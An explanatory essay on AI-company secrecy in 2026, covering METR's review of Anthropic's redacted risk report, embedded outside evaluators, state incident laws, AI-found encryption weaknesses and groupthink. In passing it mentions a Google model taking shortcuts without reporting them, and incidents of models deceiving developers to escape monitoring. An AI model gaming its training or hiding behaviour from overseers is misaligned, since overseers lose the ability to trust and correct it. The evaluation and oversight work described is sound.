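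The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was below two, so the public sentence was consistent with its best guess. But other reasonable assumptions move the estimate by far more than 0.03, so it cannot establish that the true value is below two. Admitting that the factor might exceed two would not have told a competitor how to build anything, so neither of the company's reasons for redacting METR's evidence explains why this caveat is missing from the public version. Perhaps an editor only wanted a simpler sentence. Nobody outside could have noticed the omission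 without seeing both versions.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The filing does not show that METR changed the company's mind, but it made the August wording out of date within three months.

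In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler error in the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. The report cited a survey of how employees used the models, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support much. It accepted the conclusion, largely because of other evidence that had appeared since, but found Anthropic's argument for it inadequate.

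Anthropic planned to revise the February report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could see in full. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A report can therefore rest on evidence its readers never see, even when it has no visible redactions.

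### What a reader can still check

Outsiders can repeat some of METR's work on the models that Anthropic has released. They can't check the scores of unreleased models or the dates when employees began using them. Those dates matter because employees may use a model for months to help build its successor before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

Some outsiders have tried to estimate the pace of AI progress from what companies publish. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, compares the test scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models announced about two months apart. It converts the difference into about 2.86 doublings of the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. Starting from 12 hours, this gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours. Anybody can check the multiplication,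 but the result also depends on the conversion, the published scores, and the assumption that performance on test tasks carries over to real ones.

Readers cannot look for mistakes in the redacted evidence, so they have to judge the reviewer instead. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that AI research at Anthropic has sped up by about a factor of two. If she thinks METR would reach its conclusion 80% of the time when this is true and 20% of the time when it is false, she should raise her probability to 80%. If she trusts METR less and puts those figures at 60% and 40%, she should raise it only to 60%. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

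Many people readily relied on the assessment. It shifted many observers towards expecting faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). News reports also made the estimate sound firmer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said development was happening "around twice as quickly" as a year before, but omitted that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed the limits of the evidence more fully but still considered the central finding significant.

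Redaction had mattered much less in an earlier METR study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about how to speed up research is valuable to every competitor, while evidence that an AI agent misbehaves is embarrassing.

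On some subjects there may be no outside reviewer to trust. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the company had not disclosed any independent check of the non-public evidence. The reviewers thought one was needed because the assessment depended largely on subjective evidence. They proposed that an outsider see all the data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They noted that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had already described such a procedure for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

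### Terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.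 It wanted evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols, including rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Each group has an agreed subject. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities there.

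*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out in unusual detail the terms of a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce says that this is not "employee-level" access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

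Transluce controls the wording of its report and doesn't need OpenAI's approval to release it, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public has no other way to examine these models, which may already be helping to build their successors. An unredacted version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company and can act on findings the public can't see, but its members belong to the organization whose decisions they are checking.

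Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

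| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Tests of selected models | OpenAI reviewed all publications | Publication had to wait for approval | Yes, because testers needed written approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Continuing access like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | The November assessment came out a week after the work ended | No |
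| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six weeks, on OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request one | Only over results on internal models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Four months, on four questions about subversion | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information | OpenAI can request one | Not over the report, but staff interviews need confirmation |

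OpenAI has given up the general veto it had in 2025, and its evaluators can now tell readers when a restriction affects their conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz pointed out that the new terms still fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

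Anthropic's written terms are wider, but even "narrow" redactions can remove a great deal if the most informative evidence is sensitive. METR's acceleration assessment, most of which took place before the October announcement, shows how much a company can remove when it may redact anything non-public. Nobody can yet compare the results of the two programmes, because Transluce was due to start work at OpenAI only in early December.

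Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Governments appoint bank supervisors, and banks cannot dismiss them, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, too few to follow what thousands of people at Anthropic are doing. It refuses the company's money but accepts free model access worth a good deal. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

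Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly criticized Anthropic's account of its own speed. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would hardly have published that criticism. But the objection about authority still stands, because METR could criticize the August report thanks to Anthropic's agreement to let it publish criticism, and an evaluator that expects to return next year has a reason to be careful about what it criticizes. METR meets part of the definition of outside review, since its staff did not make the decisions they examine and do not work for those who did, but they depend on Anthropic for everything they see.

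Besides access, evaluators need to know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 study of how to release GPT-2 and is now policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second group could repeat METR's analysis only if Anthropic gave it the same data.

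### What companies must report by law

Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements but not from a state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

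The law defines such incidents fairly narrowly. They include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Google would probably not have had to report its training mistake, because a model that took shortcuts without mentioning them was far from causing a catastrophe. An acceleration in research is not an incident either. However, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

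SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a passage labelled dangerous was only embarrassing. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger, so a company cannot count on their silence.

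New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. California allows five times as long to report, but New York's shorter deadline doesn't help if a company is slow to decide that it has had an incident. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, auditors will not depend on a company's invitation, because large developers must have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

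California exempts AI companies' incident reports from its public-records law, which makes companies more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking whether officials responded sensibly. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the details of the incidents and omits the companies' names.

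## The encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In the same autumn that Anthropic redacted evidence about its own research from METR's assessment, it had to decide what to publish about encryption that other people rely on. It gave its findings on lattice cryptography to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies reported these to the US government, which issued a public warning on 2 December, and have kept their methods secret.

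The findings concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that share no secret agree on a key over an open line and check each other's identity. A cipher such as DES works only once both sides have the key. Public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common systems, although nobody has built one big enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems.

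### The results Anthropic published

NIST's main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given spot, which is very hard in so many dimensions. Both schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient. Systems built on unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

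Anthropic published four papers, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). One described a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A computer had checked the proofs, so readers didn't have to trust Anthropic that the theorems were true, but they did need help understanding what the theorems meant in practice. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, had received the results two weeks before the papers came out, and CIRG published its view on the same day as the papers.

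CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack changes how fast security grows with size. Let *n* be the size of each structured component of a lattice and *k* the number of components. Leaving out smaller factors, the attack takes about

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

steps, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. To see the shape of this formula, set poly(*k*) to 1 and use logarithms to base 2. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 then raises the cost of the attack from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. If the cost grew exponentially, as 2^*n*, the same doubling would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Larger components therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

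The attack needs vastly more computation than the 2^64 operations that would be alarming. CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (a number with 302 digits) to break even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, and they are already far beyond practical reach. The stronger versions of both standards add more components and keep *n* fixed at 256, so their extra strength doesn't depend on the kind of growth that the attack undermines.

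Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considered this and the supporting proofs meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its standards.

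CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and making it easy to replace a scheme that fails. The group also urged NIST to approve more alternatives.

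Publishing the attack gave other people a chance to improve it, and CIRG expects them to do so soon. But the attack needs a large quantum computer unless someone adapts it for ordinary ones, so designers have time to respond, which makes this a fairly easy case for openness. The outside review was useful, though Anthropic chose whom to consult, and two weeks is a short time to judge a new line of attack.

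### The findings that stayed secret

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the other findings in a joint statement on 5 December. Over the previous few months, researchers at each company had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are in the mathematics and were there from the start, so repairing a program will not remove them, and users have to switch to a stronger system.

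The two companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their "methods or exact discovery timelines". Both are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

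Everything more specific comes from the press. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. In this system, a computer starts from an agreed point on a curve and adds the point to itself a secret number of times, using a special rule for addition. Anyone may see the resulting point, but finding the secret number is very hard. On a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known general method takes about 2^128 steps. A weakness in the mathematics would allow someone to find the number in fewer steps, but outsiders don't know how many fewer.

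The newspaper's sources said that the attack does not need a quantum computer and affects only a "weaker version" of the system. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The two accounts are compatible if researchers have a theoretical method that nobody has run at full scale.

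| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | In theory, how much protection larger structured lattices give against quantum computers | Some cryptography now in use, reportedly a weaker form of elliptic curves |
| What they do not affect | Unstructured lattices, or the current standards in practice | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| What an attacker needs | A quantum computer far beyond anything feasible | Reportedly only ordinary computers, but an unknown number of them |
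| What the public can check | The papers, the proofs and an outside assessment | Only statements by the companies and governments |

### From private talks to a public warning

VandeHei traces the affair to summer 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. This stayed secret for months. The New York Times reported that Anthropic knew of the elliptic-curve weakness by October at the latest and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

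By then rumours were spreading. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* described vague posts by AI company employees, researchers who claimed to have seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. Anthropic published the lattice papers on 30 November, but this settled only part of the speculation because the papers were unrelated to the weaknesses in current systems.

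On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) summarizes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Some national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The same day as the warning, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting a faster move (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

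Readers had just learned of a theoretical attack on the lattice standards when the government urged them to adopt those standards as soon as possible. Both messages could be right, but someone who had read only the headlines might have delayed adopting them.

Officials also described the danger in ways that seemed to conflict. The NSA wrote in its advisory that the AI discoveries and quantum computing together presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (Faisal, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*, 2026). In a separate statement, the White House, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

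The phrases are consistent, because a threat that will grow, or that already affects a few valuable targets, can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The NSA was also addressing people who guard information that must stay secret for decades. The companies made a stronger claim when they wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Without knowing what resources the attack requires, a reader can't tell whether the companies had evidence for this claim or were only simplifying the official one.

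Cryptocurrency investors reacted before the risk was clear. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns each coin, had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to newer encryption.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave the warning some support. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Whitehouse doesn't work for either company or the American government, but his agency is a close ally of the NSA and has not published its evidence either.

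### The reported pause

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research on cryptography and that all three had done so. The story, which appeared in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google had reportedly nearly stopped its work in November. VandeHei reported the same day that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

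Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering longer-term limits. Under these limits, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users of AI would find it harder to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

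*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies while advancing research that improves national security. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial therefore does not address the main report, because companies can stop one kind of research without slowing AI as a whole.

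Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned a pause in the joint statement. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests some unease with limits on research. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government had correctly decided to take charge of who sees such work and when.

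| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs begin telling the government about fast progress | Reported by VandeHei |
| By October | Anthropic knows of the elliptic-curve weakness and pauses related work | Reported from unnamed sources |
| November | OpenAI replicates the finding; Google halts its cryptography research | Reported from unnamed sources |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows its lattice results to outside cryptographers | Confirmed by CIRG |
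| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Public record |
| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning and eight companies support faster migration | Public record |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Public record |
| 6 December | Axios and Reuters describe the request to pause and Reuters describes the proposed limits | Request and limits not confirmed by the NSA |
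| 7 December | The New York Times names elliptic curves | Reported from unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology | Public record |

### The case for secrecy

Organizations replace cryptography slowly. A bank, for example, may have the same system in its phone app, its cash machines and equipment from dozens of suppliers. In June 2026, before the public warning, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). If the companies published a practical method of attack now, attackers could use it against systems that their owners could not replace in time. A warning without the method lets owners start replacing those systems and gives attackers less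 help.

The other danger is theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The NSA has said that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). EternalBlue showed how much damage a stolen secret can do. If the labs stop looking for attacks, there will be fewer to steal.

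Altman pointed out that even defensive research can produce dangerous results. To design a stronger system, cryptographers have to look for ways to break it, and an attack they find may also work on older systems still in use. The order in which they test systems, replace them and publish the attack therefore matters, and a single lab may not know enough about other people's systems to choose the right order.

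Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports letting the government decide but doubts that a pause on cryptography alone will achieve much, because the labs are still training more capable models. A thief who stole one of these models could ask it to find the attack, even if the lab had never looked for it. Mowshowitz estimates that the pause gains between a few months and a year or two.

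Secrecy gives the least protection to messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Suppose an organization changes its encryption in *m* years and its messages must stay private for *s* years after it sends them. If an adversary gets the attack in *a* years, it can read a message recorded just before the change too early when

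*a* < *m* + *s*.

A hospital that needs one year to change its system and must protect its records for 20 is safe only if adversaries need at least 21 years to break the encryption, and few secrets last that long. Withholding the method better protects things that only need to be secure at the time, such as a login or a payment. For recorded messages, an early warning matters more than secrecy. If Anthropic knew of the weakness by October, people sent vulnerable messages for at least a month before the government told them to hurry.

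### The objections

Users who don't know which encryption is weak can't judge whether they are exposed. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the NSA's warning as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken, while Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, pointed to RSA, an older public-key system. The Financial Times reported that RSA was not affected, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). Anyone who acted on Prince's guess by switching from RSA to a 256-bit curve would have become more exposed to the reported weakness.

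Officials can hardly give useful advice about a secret weakness without also giving clues to it. For operators who could not yet switch, the NSA advised using the strongest approved older options and referred them to a list from 2015. Wang noticed that the list had dropped a common 256-bit curve and inferred that such curves were the problem. He also suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 and disclosed it only because AI could now find it. This is not absurd, since the agency knew about the attack on DES-like ciphers long before the public did. But Wang offers it as speculation, and Whitehouse called the discovery new.

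Naming the affected system would have been an idea hazard, because it would have told attackers where to search. Now that the press has named elliptic curves, that reason for silence is much weaker. A newspaper report is enough for an attacker to start searching, but a cautious bank may want official confirmation before it spends money.

Another objection to a pause is that rivals will find the weakness anyway. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. If that is right, a pause stops the people most likely to warn the public and leaves everyone else free to continue. A pause also makes planning harder, because the labs will not know which system may fail next. Mowshowitz adds that if the labs resumed after a long pause, their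 better models might break several things in quick succession.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so they lose evidence about its strength when the attempts stop. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but the distinction between limiting disclosure and slowing research does not depend on that interest. The companies could withhold a dangerous method while continuing to test other systems and publishing which ones resisted. CIRG had asked them for this kind of information, including how much effort they devoted to each system.

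Grubbs (2026) wrote in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* on 8 December that AI models were refusing to help academic colleagues with ordinary cryptography that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic had just banned customers from using Claude to develop better attacks on widely used cryptography, and had added safeguards to enforce the ban. The company conceded that the safeguards might also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory.

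Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on cryptography, because cryptographers are a tiny share of Claude's users. The safeguards also apply to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work, so managed access does not solve the problem.

Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while small firms and university researchers go without them. In the short term, engineers would lose help identifying vulnerable systems and designing replacements while the government wants them to hurry. In the longer term, he fears that cryptographers will leave the United States or join AI labs, where they could not publish. The NSA might then gain the control over public research that it has sought at various times for half a century.

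The reported proposals go further than the voluntary scheme of 1981, under which a cryptographer could still publish over the NSA's objections. A clearance rule could keep some people from doing the research at all. One of Reuters' sources warned that non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested on 8 December that the ability to break encryption might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories.

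*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), a commentary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, cites earlier cases in which government involvement harmed security. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, and NIST then withdrew the standard.

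These cases don't show that the NSA is acting in bad faith now, and it did warn the public in December. But it also breaks foreign codes, so a right to see every finding first would let it use a weakness before anyone else knew to repair it. Outsiders were able to expose the earlier problems because the government could not stop them from studying the system or publishing what they found.

### How long the secret can last

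Two companies found weaknesses separately, so at least two labs had models that were good enough and researchers who thought of looking. The secret now depends on both companies guarding it, and on other people lacking the models, the computing power or the idea of looking.

It is less clear that this was rediscovery. The companies' joint statement does not say that they found the same weakness. The New York Times reported that OpenAI replicated Anthropic's finding, but "replicated" might mean that its researchers found the weakness unaided or that they had heard where to look. The two labs also build similar models and compete closely, so one may follow the other much faster than a foreign agency or a university would.

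Even if OpenAI independently found the same weakness one month after Anthropic, a single gap says little about the usual delay. Suppose a comparable lab is equally likely to make the discovery at any time, with an average wait of *μ* months. The chance that it takes no more than *t* months is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*μ*).

With *t* = 1, this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5% when *μ* is between about 0.27 and 39.5 months. One observed gap of a month is therefore consistent with an average wait of anywhere from eight days to more than three years. One gap is not enough to estimate a yearly rediscovery rate, which studies of software flaws estimated from hundreds of cases.

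Estimates of how far other developers lag behind the American labs give another rough guide to when they might find the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Counting from October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly knew of the weakness, that lag would end in January 2027. Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models that anyone can download to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, or between April and July 2027. Mowshowitz's own guess is about twelve months, or October 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems by the middle of 2027, but all of these dates come well before the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031.

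The dates could be too early, because someone still has to direct a model that can find an attack and pay for the computing. They could also be too late, because rivals now know that the weakness exists and have read where it probably is, which the first discoverers did not know when they started. A foreign intelligence agency that found it would probably say nothing, so the companies may not learn when their secrecy has stopped working.

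## What the cases share and why closed groups err

Groups that kept dangerous findings secret often learned of their mistakes late, and usually from somebody else.

| Case | Who decided | Who could object | Who outside could check | Date for reconsidering | How an error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Breit's committee | Authors, who could refuse | Nobody | None | No clear error |
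| Castle Bravo forecast, 1954 | Weapon designers | The task force running the test | Nobody | None | The yield was over twice the forecast |
| US classified records | Individual officials | Others with clearances | The appeals panel | 25 years, with exemptions | Audits and appeals |
| Attack on ciphers, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | Insiders only | A Senate committee, on tampering | None | Others rediscovered the attack |
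| EternalBlue, about 2012 | The NSA | Insiders only | Nobody | None known | The tool leaked and attackers used it |
| Bird flu papers, 2011 | Authors and journals, on a board's advice | Board members | WHO experts | None | The authors corrected a misunderstanding |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Discoverers and journal editors | A peer reviewer | Other laboratories, from 2014 | None | Those laboratories tested the strain |
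| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Anyone, since the plan was public | Users of the smaller versions | Six months | No clear error |
| DNA-screening study, 2023 | Microsoft researchers | Partners in a confidential group | Researchers whom IBBIS approves | No fixed date | None known |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Insiders only | METR | None known | METR compared the public and private versions |
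| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Two companies and the US government | Unknown | Britain's cybersecurity agency | None known | None known |

In most of these cases, the people who decided whether to keep a finding secret had made it themselves or worked for the organization that had. Breit's committee and the bird flu board judged other people's papers, though neither was fully independent.

Few of the groups set a date for reconsidering. OpenAI gave itself six months, and most historical government records lose their classification after 25 years. Since 2017, the government's board on software flaws has had to review each flaw it keeps secret once a year. The editors who withheld the toxin's sequence would reconsider once there was an effective antitoxin.

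Errors mostly came to light when someone outside the group obtained the material or found the same thing. Corrections came sooner when outsiders at least knew a decision had been made. The bird flu board changed its advice after four months and METR disputed Anthropic's August wording by November, but the attack on ciphers stayed secret for about 16 years.

Some closed groups were right or caught their own mistakes. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere reached the correct answer with no outside check, and Google's engineers found the fault in their own training run. Secrecy doesn't always lead to errors, so an explanation of the failures has to show why it makes errors more likely or makes them last longer.

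### Groupthink and its evidence

Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from American foreign-policy disasters, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He compared them with two decisions he considered good, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out his theory as a chain of causes.

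Groupthink starts with a cohesive group, one whose members feel strongly attached to it. It becomes likely when the group is also cut off from outsiders, the leader pushes a favoured answer, nobody insists on methodical procedure, and the members share a background and ideology. Stress raises the risk, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's. Recent failures or a moral dilemma can also shake their confidence and make agreement more attractive.

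Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters, and mistake silence for agreement, while self-appointed "mindguards" shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, Janis predicted, the group considers too few alternatives and objectives, neglects the risks of its preferred choice, and does not reconsider options it has rejected. It also searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan in case that choice fails.

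A group guarding a dangerous finding seems prone to groupthink because rules cut it off from outsiders, vetting may make its members more alike, and they usually believe they face a serious threat. But researchers have had trouble confirming the theory. Aldag and Fuller found "little support for the full groupthink model" in the studies up to 1993. None of those studies had tested the whole model, and each had produced some results that did not agree with it.

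Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, was more sympathetic to the theory and counted ten historical decisions that careful analysis had confirmed as groupthink. But cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition for groupthink, did not predict it in either of the two studies that compared a range of cases. Evidence from 11 laboratory studies did not support the role of cohesion any better. In some of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends.

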